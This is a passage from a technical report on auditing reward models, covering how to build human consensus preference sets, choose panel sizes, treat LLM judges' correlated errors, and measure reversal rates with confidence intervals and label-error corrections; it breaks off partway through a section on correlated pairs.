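*Whose Gold?* measures how much the choice of annotator pool matters in MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair and could call it a tie. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs, so on half the dataset any "expert verdict" depends on an arbitrary rule for settling splits. The main analysis avoids such rules by keeping only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts' verdict differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% (about 265 pairs).

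The paper finds a similar result in human votes on MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues' study of LLM judges. The two groups of voters were the benchmark's creators and the experts they recruited. On the 246 pairs where each group agreed internally, the groups reached different verdicts on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%. The 8.5% is only about 21 pairs, so its 95% interval is roughly 6% to 13%.

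Keeping only internally unanimous pairs means that each of these conflicts is between two groups whose members all agreed. The paper calls 9.2% a floor, because the excluded pairs are probably harder. That figure covers only the unanimous pairs, and the rate for the whole dataset depends on how one counts split groups. If a split counts as a tie, the groups name opposite winners on 2.5% of all 10,461 pairs. These are the same roughly 265 pairs, divided by a larger total. Under another rule, the figure is 29.8%.

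The 9.2% could arise even if experts and crowdworkers want the same things, because with only two votes per group, chance alone can produce two groups that are each unanimous and opposed to each other. In the invented half-and-half dataset, two groups of two annotators from the same pool would pick opposite winners on about 12% of the response pairs where both groups were unanimous. That dataset has no ties, so the comparison with the 9.2% is rough. A proper control would compare experts with other experts, which requires at least four expert votes per response pair.

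The disagreements also tend to cancel out in averages. Experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in MultiPref identically, although the paper estimates that with ten models, changing the annotator pool would change at least one model's rank 86% of the time. An audit counts individual pairs, so the disagreements don't cancel out there. The choice of pool can also favor some models over others. Three LLM judges agreed with crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with experts, so a judge's reversal rate may be higher on a consensus set built by experts.

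SummEval, a dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, provides stronger evidence of a real difference between pools. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) found that one crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, and one expert's at 0.60 to 0.93 with the average of the other two. Yet the two panels' averages never correlated above 0.07. Each panel was consistent enough that random error can't explain this, so adding more crowdworkers wouldn't bring their ratings closer to the experts'. The cause could be the people or the procedure, because the crowdworkers rated once while the experts rated in two rounds.

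### Votes that are not independent

In the second round, the SummEval experts could see one another's first-round scores, and their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Discussion may have corrected real mistakes, but the three experts' votes were no longer independent, so $0.05^{1/n}$ overstates what their agreement proves.

The problem is worse with LLM judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often ten open-weight judges made the same mistakes on pairs from RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which makes ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree. If we put 3.51 into the formula as a rough guide, the lower bound falls from 74% to 43%. Using judges from different model families didn't remove the shared errors.

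Auditors can't simply enlarge a small human panel with model votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an LLM could replace one human annotator per item without increasing disagreement within the panel by more than about 10%. Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, the LLM passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. A pass supports replacing only one vote per item, because the same model would mostly repeat its answer if asked again.

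Human annotators usually judge many items, so one person's quirks can affect many panels. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models using a dataset in which the same 123 people rated 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation ignored repeat raters and 0.045 when it accounted for them. Recruiting more people and limiting how many pairs each one judges would reduce the problem.

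### Predicting a withheld vote

One way to test a consensus set is to withhold one annotator's vote and check how often it matches the others' unanimous choice. In the half-and-half dataset, when two annotators agree, a third agrees with them 79% of the time, and when nine agree, a tenth does so 95% of the time. This rate estimates the average population agreement on pairs where the other annotators were unanimous, without assuming a prior.

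In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) analyzed HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 40,000 response pairs whose annotators also reported how strongly they preferred a response. They withheld each vote in turn, kept the cases where all the remaining annotators favored the same response, and grouped these cases by the average strength of the remaining votes, from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better").

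| Average strength of the other votes | Withheld votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger preferences are more reproducible, but caution that the 100% figures don't imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3. They also warn against testing a label with the votes that produced it. When they tested labels this way, agreement was 100% at every preference strength, and they don't count that result as an independent check.

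The withheld votes aren't fully independent either, because of the dataset's cleaning rules. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five votes per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if any two of those differed by more than 2 points. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero, so two opposing votes can survive only if both are "slightly better". If either of the two remaining votes was stronger than that, a withheld vote for the other response would have removed the whole pair. The cleaning therefore guarantees the 100% in the lower two rows.

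The counts fit this explanation. The roughly 118 dissenting votes all fall in the top row, and the totals imply that each came from a panel that split two to one. Wang and colleagues label a split panel a tie because its average rounds to zero, so every HelpSteer3 pair with a winner appears to be a 3–0 vote. Some of these may originally have been 3–2, with both dissenting votes discarded as outliers. For a meaningful test, auditors would have to withhold a vote before any such cleaning.

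### Asking the same person again

People don't always agree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing what they had chosen before. Each comparison was between two chatbot answers to a question the participant had previously asked, and only one answer used personal information about them. Participants chose the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better".

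With 46 choices, the 95% interval for the larger figure is roughly 60% to 84%, and it should be wider because the choices came from only ten people. Switching to "about the same" also counted as not repeating the choice. People may be more consistent about a garbled summary or a wrong date than about whether an answer should use personal information, which is a matter of taste. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports high inconsistency among qualified evaluators, though on complex, high-quality responses. A strong preference from one person is therefore a poor substitute for votes from several people, and an occasional dissenting vote may be a lapse rather than a different opinion.

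### Choosing a threshold and a panel size

Existing datasets rarely have enough votes to establish 90% agreement. Pandita, Welty and colleagues note that three to five votes per item are common. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on image preferences, used 9 to 19 annotators per pair and trained only on pairs with a "confidence level" above 95%. If that means the vote share, every panel had to be unanimous, since 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. Unanimous panels of 9 to 19 give lower bounds on agreement of only 72% to 85%. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended questions, and even a 25–0 vote would give a lower bound of only 89%.

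The right panel size depends on what the auditor wants to claim. To say that a model reversed a near-unanimous preference on one particular pair, the auditor needs about 29 votes on that pair. To estimate a reversal rate, the auditor may need only enough votes to keep an ideal model's apparent reversal rate well below the rate being measured. Ten votes would be enough in the half-and-half dataset, where an ideal model's apparent reversal rate is 0.2%, but too few to measure a 1% reversal rate if nine pairs in ten were coin flips. Consistent with this, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that, for evaluations more generally, the smallest labeling budget that gave reliable comparisons almost always had more than ten votes per item.

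The threshold must also be lower than the agreement on the pairs the auditor hopes to keep. A pair with 95% agreement has a 23% chance of a 29–0 vote, but only a 5% chance of a 59–0 vote. An auditor who required a 59–0 vote to establish 95% agreement would therefore discard nearly all such pairs.

Sequential labeling reduces the number of votes a large panel needs. The auditor collects votes one at a time and drops a pair at the first disagreement. If annotators are evenly split on a pair, the auditor drops it after three votes on average. The table gives the average number of votes needed to obtain each pair in the consensus set, again for the half-and-half dataset.

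| Votes required, all unanimous | Cost per accepted pair, full panel for every pair | Cost per accepted pair, stopping at the first disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 votes | 18 votes |
| 29 | 257 votes | 82 votes |

A consensus set of 1,000 pairs would therefore take about 18,000 votes at the lower standard and 82,000 at the higher one. Stopping at a pair's first dissenting vote doesn't weaken the evidence, because that pair would have failed anyway, but it requires the auditor to fix the final panel size in advance. *JABER* (2026), which treats buying extra labels as a planning problem, notes that judging a step only by its immediate result can undervalue that step. A fourth vote after a 3–0 start establishes little on its own, but the pair can't reach 29 votes without it.

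Auditors who want to allow for occasional mistakes by annotators can accept one dissenting vote, but they then need 46 votes in total to establish 90% agreement. This rule accepts 92% of pairs with 99% agreement, up from 75% under the 29–0 rule. Auditors should choose this rule before labeling begins and drop a pair only at the second dissent. If they try for 29–0 first and extend the panel to 46 whenever one person disagrees, each pair gets two chances to pass, and a pair with exactly 90% agreement is accepted 7% of the time instead of 5%.

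## How is a held-out consensus set built?

To build a consensus set, auditors show candidate pairs to panels, keep the pairs on which a panel agrees, and ask new people to confirm the result. Existing datasets can supply candidates and sometimes votes, but some reward models were trained on those datasets.

### Choosing prompts and responses

The pairs should resemble those the reward model will score in use. For a general chatbot, the prompts should be real requests, in roughly the proportions people make them. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues took general and scientific prompts from a collection of a million chatbot conversations and sampled them to cover different topics and levels of complexity.

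During reinforcement learning, a reward model mostly ranks responses written by a single policy. HelpSteer3 pairs responses from two different models, drawn from 17 that were popular in August 2024. These responses may differ more than two responses from a current policy would. Auditors should therefore draw some pairs from a single model, ideally the policy that the reward model will train.

Contested prompts yield few consensus pairs. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) describes a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four responses per prompt, on subjects such as universal basic income. OpenAI generated three of the four responses to represent different opinions. This design is good for studying disagreement but inefficient for finding unanimous preferences.

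### Collecting the votes

Annotators shouldn't know which model wrote which response, and each annotator should see the two responses in a random order. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compared AI answers with answers by forum users, hid the source and randomized the order for each pair. For a consensus set, randomizing once per pair isn't enough if the whole panel sees the same order. According to *Whose Gold?*, the labels in MultiPref favor response B over response A by 1.78 to 1. If a habit of picking the second response caused a skew that large, five annotators who saw two equally good responses in the same order would agree unanimously 11% of the time, compared with 6% if each saw a random order.

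Annotators also need a way to report that they have no preference. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) forbade ties and relied on a majority of three or more annotators to settle doubtful pairs. That may be good enough for training data, but in a consensus set, annotators who have no preference and are forced to choose will sometimes agree unanimously by chance. People use the option when they have it. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students compare chatbot responses, and 20% of their choices were "none".

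Auditors must then decide whether a tie breaks unanimity. Zhang and colleagues count a pair as high-agreement if no annotator chose the response that the majority rejected, so three votes for A and one tie would qualify. Counting ties as dissent is safer, because the audit looks for cases where the model reverses a preference that every annotator shares, and an annotator who marks a tie doesn't share it.

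Votes should also be independent, so annotators shouldn't discuss the pairs before voting. Gooding and Mansoor report that the researchers who built the TL;DR comparisons agreed on 65% to 80% of pairs before discussing them, depending on the type of comparison, and on about 95% afterward. An annotator who consults a chatbot isn't voting independently either, so it makes sense to follow Wang and colleagues, who allowed internet searches but prohibited LLM tools.

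Auditors should remove careless annotators based on their behavior, not their opinions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete response pairs and other irregularities. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* flagged any pair that took under three minutes, when the expected time was 10 to 15. By contrast, *HPSv3* admitted annotators only if they made the same choice as professional artists on at least 16 of 20 image pairs. This selects people who are competent but who also share the artists' taste, so a unanimous vote among them is weaker evidence of what other people prefer.

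The auditor should store every vote separately, with an anonymous annotator ID, the display order and the time taken. Others can then apply a different threshold, treat ties differently or check whether a few annotators decided much of the set.

### Selecting pairs and confirming them

Some contested pairs get a unanimous vote by luck, so a panel's votes overstate how much annotators agree on the pairs it selects. In the half-and-half dataset from the previous section, new annotators would agree with a 5–0 panel only about 92% of the time.

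The confirming votes should therefore come from people who took no part in the selection. One new vote on each of 1,000 pairs would measure average agreement to within about two percentage points. With more votes per pair, the auditor could drop pairs that attract dissent, but those votes would then be part of the selection and would also overstate agreement. A simple solution is to finish dropping pairs first, then ask one new person about each remaining pair and report the result without dropping any more.

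Hitzig and colleagues took a similar precaution. Their participants had written criteria for good responses after reading the responses, so testing the criteria on the same people and text would have been circular. The researchers generated new responses to 140 of the prompts and recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people to rank them. Two independent groups of native speakers judged everything in *IndoPref* (2025), a dataset of Indonesian prompts. Their relevance ratings agreed at 0.965, where 1 is perfect agreement, so one group can sometimes closely reproduce another's judgments, at least on a narrow question.

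The new annotators should come from the same pool as the original panel and answer the same question in the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev had their students rate each response separately and also compare the two directly. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched their direct choice only 60% of the time. The pairs that caused the widest disagreement in each format overlapped by only about 25%. If the new annotators used a different format, a failure to confirm the original preference might be due to the format rather than the preference itself.

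### Holding pairs out of training

Auditors can hold data out by prompt, by response-generating model or by annotator, and each guards against a different shortcut.

Holding out by prompt means that no prompt in the consensus set appears in the training data, even with other responses. This matters because four responses to one prompt make six pairs, and a reward model that has learned five of them can often predict the sixth. Wang and colleagues chose a different source for HelpSteer3's general and scientific prompts to avoid overlap with HelpSteer2, but the code and multilingual prompts came from the same source as HelpSteer2's. For *IndoPref*, native speakers wrote many prompts from scratch, which avoids most overlap but may produce less typical requests.

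A reward model can also learn to recognize the style of a model whose responses usually won in training. To guard against this, the consensus set should include responses from models whose outputs weren't in the training data. However, different models can still write similar text. *Artificial Hivemind* collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and found average similarities of 71% to 82% between different models, and two models in the Qwen family wrote the same motto word for word. Auditors should therefore compare the responses as well as the models' names.

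Finally, annotators and the companies that manage them have labeling habits. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one contractor mostly gave firm preferences, while those from another gave more hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors' training may partly explain this, though the prompts also differed. A reward model that has learned such habits will score higher if the same people label the test set. Using new annotators for the test set prevents this only if none of them labeled the training data.

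Checking what a model was trained on takes some investigation because developers often combine datasets under new names. For example, HelpSteer2 is part of both Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference. Zhang and colleagues tested two large reward models only on MultiPref because both models' training data included versions of HelpSteer2. Similarly, the high-agreement image pairs in *HPSv3* can't be used to audit the HPSv3 model because it was trained on them.

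If the training data are public, the auditor can search them for identical prompts, long shared passages and close paraphrases. If they are secret, the best protection is to write and label new pairs after the model's release. The auditor could also compare the model's reversal rates on new and published pairs of similar difficulty. A much lower rate on the published pairs would suggest that they were in the training data, though the two sets may differ in other ways.

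Reversals on training pairs are still informative, but they belong in a separate count. They can't be failures to generalize, so they point to a problem in fitting the data, such as those Ge and colleagues described.

### Which existing data could serve

Several recent datasets have larger panels than older ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, in which people from five countries chose the best of four responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* has the largest consistent panels.

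| Data | What people judged | Votes per pair | Main drawback for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR comparisons | Summaries of Reddit posts, 64,832 judgments | Uneven, up to 22 | One narrow task; many pairs lack a large panel |
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses | 4 | Two votes from each of two pools |
| HelpSteer2, individual labels | About 12,000 pairs of chatbot responses | 3 to 5 | People rated responses separately; common in training data |
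| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 pairs of chatbot responses | 3 after cleaning | No ties; cleaning removed dissenting votes |
| MT-Bench | Answers from six models, 3,355 votes | Varies | Small; only 292 pairs have votes from both pools |
| Habermas Machine | 2,710 sets of four AI-written statements | 5 | Statements for group deliberation, not chatbot answers |
| *Artificial Hivemind* | 500 pairs of open-ended responses | 25 | Few pairs; frequent disagreement |
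| Community Alignment | 2,582 prompts, best of four responses | 10 or more | Responses written to express different values |
| CoVal | 986 prompts, four responses each | About 17 | Prompts chosen to be contested |

In the Habermas Machine data, five people ranked four statements on each discussion topic. Converting these rankings to pairs gives six per topic and 16,260 in all. Nasipuri and colleagues extract the pairs in which all five people ranked the same statement higher. A statement that everyone ranked last produces three of these unanimous pairs, so the pairs aren't independent.

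Community Alignment contains less preference information for each prompt, because people named only their favorite response. If all ten people choose response A, they all prefer it to each of the other three. If six choose A and four choose B, the data don't show how those four would have ranked A against C.

Two well-known datasets can't be used. PRISM, which collected conversations with a diverse group of people, assigned only one participant to each conversation, so no pair has a second vote. The original HelpSteer2 release has only combined scores, which can hide disagreement. For example, an average margin of 1 point for A could mean that all three raters favored A by 1 point, or that two favored A by 3 points and 1 point while the third favored B by 1 point.

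None of the datasets in the table combines prompts typical of an ordinary chatbot with ten or more votes on every pair. The most practical option is probably to treat MultiPref's 4–0 pairs as candidates and buy new votes on them from a clearly specified pool of annotators. This avoids paying to eliminate thousands of contested pairs.

### The bias toward easy pairs

People agree most often when one response is obviously worse, so a consensus set tends to contain mostly obvious contrasts. In the TL;DR comparisons, the researchers' agreement ranged from about 65%, when both summaries came from the same policy, to about 80%, when one came from an early model and the other from the post's author.

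Selecting unanimous pairs magnifies this difference. If all pairs within a group split the population in the same proportion, 65% agreement between two people on close pairs corresponds to a 77–23 split, and 80% agreement on easy pairs to an 89–11 split. A panel of ten would be unanimous on 8% of the close pairs and 30% of the easy ones, so an auditor who started with equal numbers of each would end up with a consensus set that was 80% easy pairs.

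If a reward model reversed 1% of the easy consensus pairs and 10% of the close ones, its reversal rate on this set would be 2.8%. But reinforcement learning mostly involves close pairs, because the responses come from the same policy, so the 10% rate would be the relevant one.

Gooding and Mansoor compare easily labeled pairs to low-hanging fruit. An ungrammatical summary is easy to reject, while a factual mistake takes more work to find. A consensus set full of ungrammatical summaries would therefore be a poor test of whether the reward model respects agreement on facts. There can be good reasons to favor easy pairs, however. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs in which people had called one option "much better", because the "slightly better" choices were too inconsistent.

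Reward models may reverse more consensus pairs when the responses are close in quality, but this is less certain. *Artificial Hivemind* found that the scores of reward models and LLM judges correlated less with human ratings when people considered the responses similar in quality. But correlations tend to fall when ratings span a narrower range, and people often disagreed about these responses. The result therefore makes a higher reversal rate on close consensus pairs plausible but doesn't measure it.

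One remedy is to group the candidate pairs by how similar their responses are, collect a set number of consensus pairs from each group, and report each group's reversal rate separately. The measure of similarity must not depend on the votes. A pair that many annotators call equally good can't also have a unanimous winner, so grouping by their opinions would leave the group with the most similar responses empty. Auditors could measure how much wording the responses share, or compare their embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent meaning. Comparing the models that wrote the responses is a poor substitute. In MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers disagreed about equally often whether the two models were closely matched in quality (48% of pairs) or far apart (51%).

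At the rates above, the auditor needs about 13 candidates for each close pair that passes a panel of ten, compared with three or four for each easy pair. But the theory in the earlier sections predicts reversals on pairs with similar wording and a clear preference, because the model's features barely distinguish the responses.

Another remedy is to construct such pairs by taking a good response and making it worse in one known respect, for example by changing a dose, deleting a warning or giving the wrong year. People must still vote on each pair, because if half the panel overlooks the wrong dose, the pair can test correctness but not consensus.

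The damage must also be the only difference a reward model can use to choose between the responses. Wang and colleagues point out that in the math section of RewardBench, the preferred solutions put the final answer in a box while the rejected ones put it under a heading, so a reward model could pass by learning the format. In their follow-up study, Hitzig and colleagues rewrote a popular response to meet more of the participants' criteria, and separately made the same number of general improvements that ignored the criteria. An auditor could likewise make one harmful edit to a copy of the response and one harmless edit of similar size to another, so that a reward model can't identify the worse response by signs of editing.

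Constructed pairs show which defects a model misses, but the auditor chooses how many of each defect to include. Averaging these pairs with natural ones would make the reversal rate depend on that choice, such as how many pairs contain a wrong dose.

### Can panels of language models replace people?

A panel of LLM judges costs much less than a panel of people, and its members often agree. In *TaP* (2025), LLM annotators agreed with one another on over 90% of 300 sampled preference pairs, well above the agreement among people. Their agreement with people was lower, close to 80% in some comparisons and 90% at best. *TaP* takes these figures as evidence that LLM labels are reliable. But judges that make the same mistakes, like the ten in the previous section, would also agree with one another often.

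Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this on 1,000 pairs of sentences, each already labeled by a hundred people. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors were so strongly correlated that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with the fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

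The models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and matched the human majority on 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. If an auditor used such labels, a perfect reward model would appear to get about 9% of the consensus set wrong. The error rate might be lower on clear cases, since the sample deliberately included sentences that people found ambiguous, but the auditor wouldn't know which cases were clear without human votes.

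More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges were again worth only about two independent votes. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a panel of them would still be unreliable if its members made the same ones.

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison with human consensus in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*. They trained a reward model to score grammatical corrections, using only pairs on which all three LLM judges agreed. To check those labels, four people judged 50 pairs on which the LLMs agreed and 50 on which they split two to one.

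| LLM vote | Pairs | At least three of four people agreed | LLM choice matched theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 50 | 31 | 24 of 31 (77.4%) |
| 2–1 | 50 | 19 | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

The 77.4% comes from only 31 pairs, so its 95% interval is roughly 60% to 89%. Even so, people confirmed the LLMs' choice on just 24 of the 50 unanimous pairs, and three votes out of four is a much looser standard than an audit would normally require.

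If LLMs only screen candidates and people cast the final votes, the set avoids the wrong labels, but screening can still hide reversals. The 19 pairs in the bottom row had a human consensus, but a rule that kept only pairs with unanimous LLM votes would have discarded all of them. LLMs also disagreed with people most often on these pairs. Reward models usually start from language models and may share their biases, so discarding such pairs would probably make a reward model look better than it is.

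LLM votes also depend on details that wouldn't matter to a person. In *Whose Gold?*, one judge gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of pairs when the required output format changed but the question did not.

A safer use of model agreement is to decide what people should review first. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, looked for wrong answer keys in a benchmark for models that interpret images. They flagged 134 of 1,500 questions on which every readable model answer was the same and contradicted the key. They didn't treat this as proof that the key was wrong, because two models that were both wrong chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. They recommend sending the flagged questions to human reviewers. Auditors of reward models could similarly send people more of the pairs that LLMs find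 easy, where a human consensus is more likely, as long as they also sample the other pairs at a known rate and weight the results accordingly.

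## How is the reversal rate measured?

Counting reversals on a consensus set is simple, but the count depends on a few rules that the auditor should choose beforehand. Some apparent reversals will be labeling errors.

### Scoring the pairs

For each pair, the auditor follows four steps:

1. Format the prompt and each response with the reward model's own chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply.
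2. Run the model on each response separately and record the two scores.
3. Compute the margin, $m = r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})$.
4. Count a reversal if $m < -\tau$, a correct ranking if $m > \tau$, and a tie otherwise. The tolerance $\tau$ is a small number chosen before anyone sees the scores.

The reversal rate is the number of reversals divided by the number of pairs, including ties.

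The template matters because a reward model learns to score text in a particular format, and its scores for unfamiliar formats may mean little. The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), five reward models scored 42% to 59% on one test, where guessing would give 50%. The same models scored 69% to 79% when the prompt included an instruction that matched the task.

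Rounding can create false ties. Many models run in bfloat16, a compact number format whose values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so scores of 20.01 and 20.05 both become 20. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) describes such ties in search models and proposes computing the final score at higher precision, which should also work for reward models.

No single tolerance suits every model, because their scores are on different scales. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for eight answers to "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". A Skywork model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who both won titles that year. Another model, ArmoRM, scored all eight names between 0.031 and 0.084. The tolerance was 3 for the Skywork model and 0.008 for ArmoRM.

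The Skywork model also gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who didn't win, so a wrong answer scored 0.5 higher than Farah. With a tolerance of 3, this counts as a tie. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 3 means a predicted preference of 95%, so that tolerance would count confident reversals as ties. An audit needs a much smaller tolerance, such as 0.02, which treats predictions between 49.5% and 50.5% as ties. Even that would miss the reversal in Ge and colleagues' counterexample, where the margin was about 0.002, so the auditor should also report the count with no tolerance.

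Ties matter most for models that grade responses in whole numbers. In *IdeaReward* (2026), LLM-based graders of research ideas often gave both ideas the same score on more than 40% to 60% of pairs. If a grader ties on half of 1,000 pairs and reverses the human preference on 60, its reversal rate is 6% of all pairs but 12% of the pairs it decided. How ties are counted can also change how models rank. When *IsoVRBench* (2026) left ties out instead of counting them as wrong, one video reward model moved from seventh place to second. Averaging repeated grades removes most ties. In *IRPM* (2026), using the average of eight grades per response reduced the tie rate from 8.2% to 0.47%.

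### Judges that compare two responses

A judge that sees both responses at once needs two runs per pair, with the order swapped in the second. The pair counts as a reversal only if the judge picks the rejected response both times. If the judge picks the response shown first in both runs, or declares a tie in only one, its verdict depends on the order, and the pair belongs in a separate count.

An audit that showed each pair in only one order could badly overstate the reversal rate. Suppose a judge always picks the first response on 30% of the consensus pairs and gets the rest right. With one random order per pair, its measured reversal rate would be 15%, although it never prefers a rejected response in both orders.

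*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that four judges picked the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs when they had to choose a winner. The judges usually favored the summary placed next to the article. Order disagreement fell by 44% to 65% when they could answer "Equal" and were asked to reflect before choosing. These summaries were similar in length and content, so order probably matters less on consensus pairs. It may also matter less for newer judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in the 2026 LLM judges it tested, although typed decision models, a cheaper class of judges, all had one.

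The two runs count as one observation. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) points out that treating the two orders as independent would double the apparent sample size. If a judge gives probabilities, averaging them over both orders removes the position bias but hides which verdicts were unstable.

### The uncertainty in the rate

Suppose a reward model reverses 60 of 1,000 consensus pairs and ranks the other 940 correctly. Its observed reversal rate is 6%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate:

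$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of pairs and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from 4.7% to 7.6%. The same 6% rate would give an interval of 2.8% to 12.5% with 100 pairs and 5.6% to 6.5% with 10,000 pairs.

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works about as well for 60 reversals but fails when there are very few. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that when a model makes no errors, this formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

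If an auditor finds no reversals in 300 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 3,000 pairs without a reversal.

### Correcting for wrong labels

Because small panels sometimes agree by chance, some consensus labels will be wrong, and a wrong label makes a correct ranking look like a reversal. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are wrong, independently of what the model does, then the observed rate $q$ depends on the true rate $r$ as follows:

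$$q = r(1-e) + (1-r)e \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{q-e}{1-2e}$$

If 2% of the labels are wrong, the corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.04), or about 4.2%. About 19 of the 60 apparent reversals would be label errors and 41 would be real. About one more real reversal would be missed because its label is wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a more general version of this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It allows for a different error rate in each direction and for uncertainty about those rates. If the auditor estimated the 2% by finding 10 wrong labels in a random sample of 500, the interval for the corrected rate would be roughly 2% to 6%.

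The reversal rate has to be estimated from large panels. One new vote per pair isn't enough, because on a pair with 95% agreement, one new vote in twenty will contradict a correct label.

The formula gives a negative result when the observed rate is lower than the label error rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. A negative result may be due to chance, but it can also mean that the independence assumption is wrong.

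That assumption is doubtful because wrong labels are most common on pairs that divide people fairly evenly, where reward models may also be less reliable. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong and the model ranks only half of those pairs correctly. The wrong labels then create ten false reversals and hide ten real ones, so the true rate is 6%, the same as the observed rate. The same thing, such as a confident tone, might also mislead both the model and the panel. If the model agreed with all 20 wrong labels, all 60 observed reversals would be real and another 20 would be hidden, for a true rate of 8%. If it disagreed with all 20, the true rate would be 4%, so the corrected rate of 4.2% is close to the lowest possible value.

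*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a text classifier on labels from the same source as its training labels. A second labeler disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels, and the disputed items accounted for 11% of the classifier's mistakes. At an error rate of 10%, roughly the classifier's rate on one test set, those mistakes amount to only about 1 percentage point. Subtracting the full 3.5 points from the error rate would have made the classifier look too accurate. Its predictions apparently matched most of the disputed labels, either because those labels were right or because it had learned the same errors.

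If label errors depend on the items, little can be concluded without outside information such as a validation set, according to *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019). The auditor can create a validation set by having large new panels judge all 60 apparent reversals and a random sample of the other 940 pairs. Suppose 41 of the 60 hold up, and one label in a sample of 200 is wrong. Scaled up to 940 pairs, that is about five hidden reversals, which gives an estimated total of about 46 reversals in 1,000 pairs, or 4.6%. This method doesn't require independence, but it is imprecise, because one wrong label in 200 is consistent with anywhere from 1 to 26 hidden reversals.

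### Several pairs from one prompt

The Wilson interval assumes that the pairs are independent. If 250 prompts each supplied four pairs, a model that misunderstands one prompt may reverse all four. For groups of $k$ pairs whose outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

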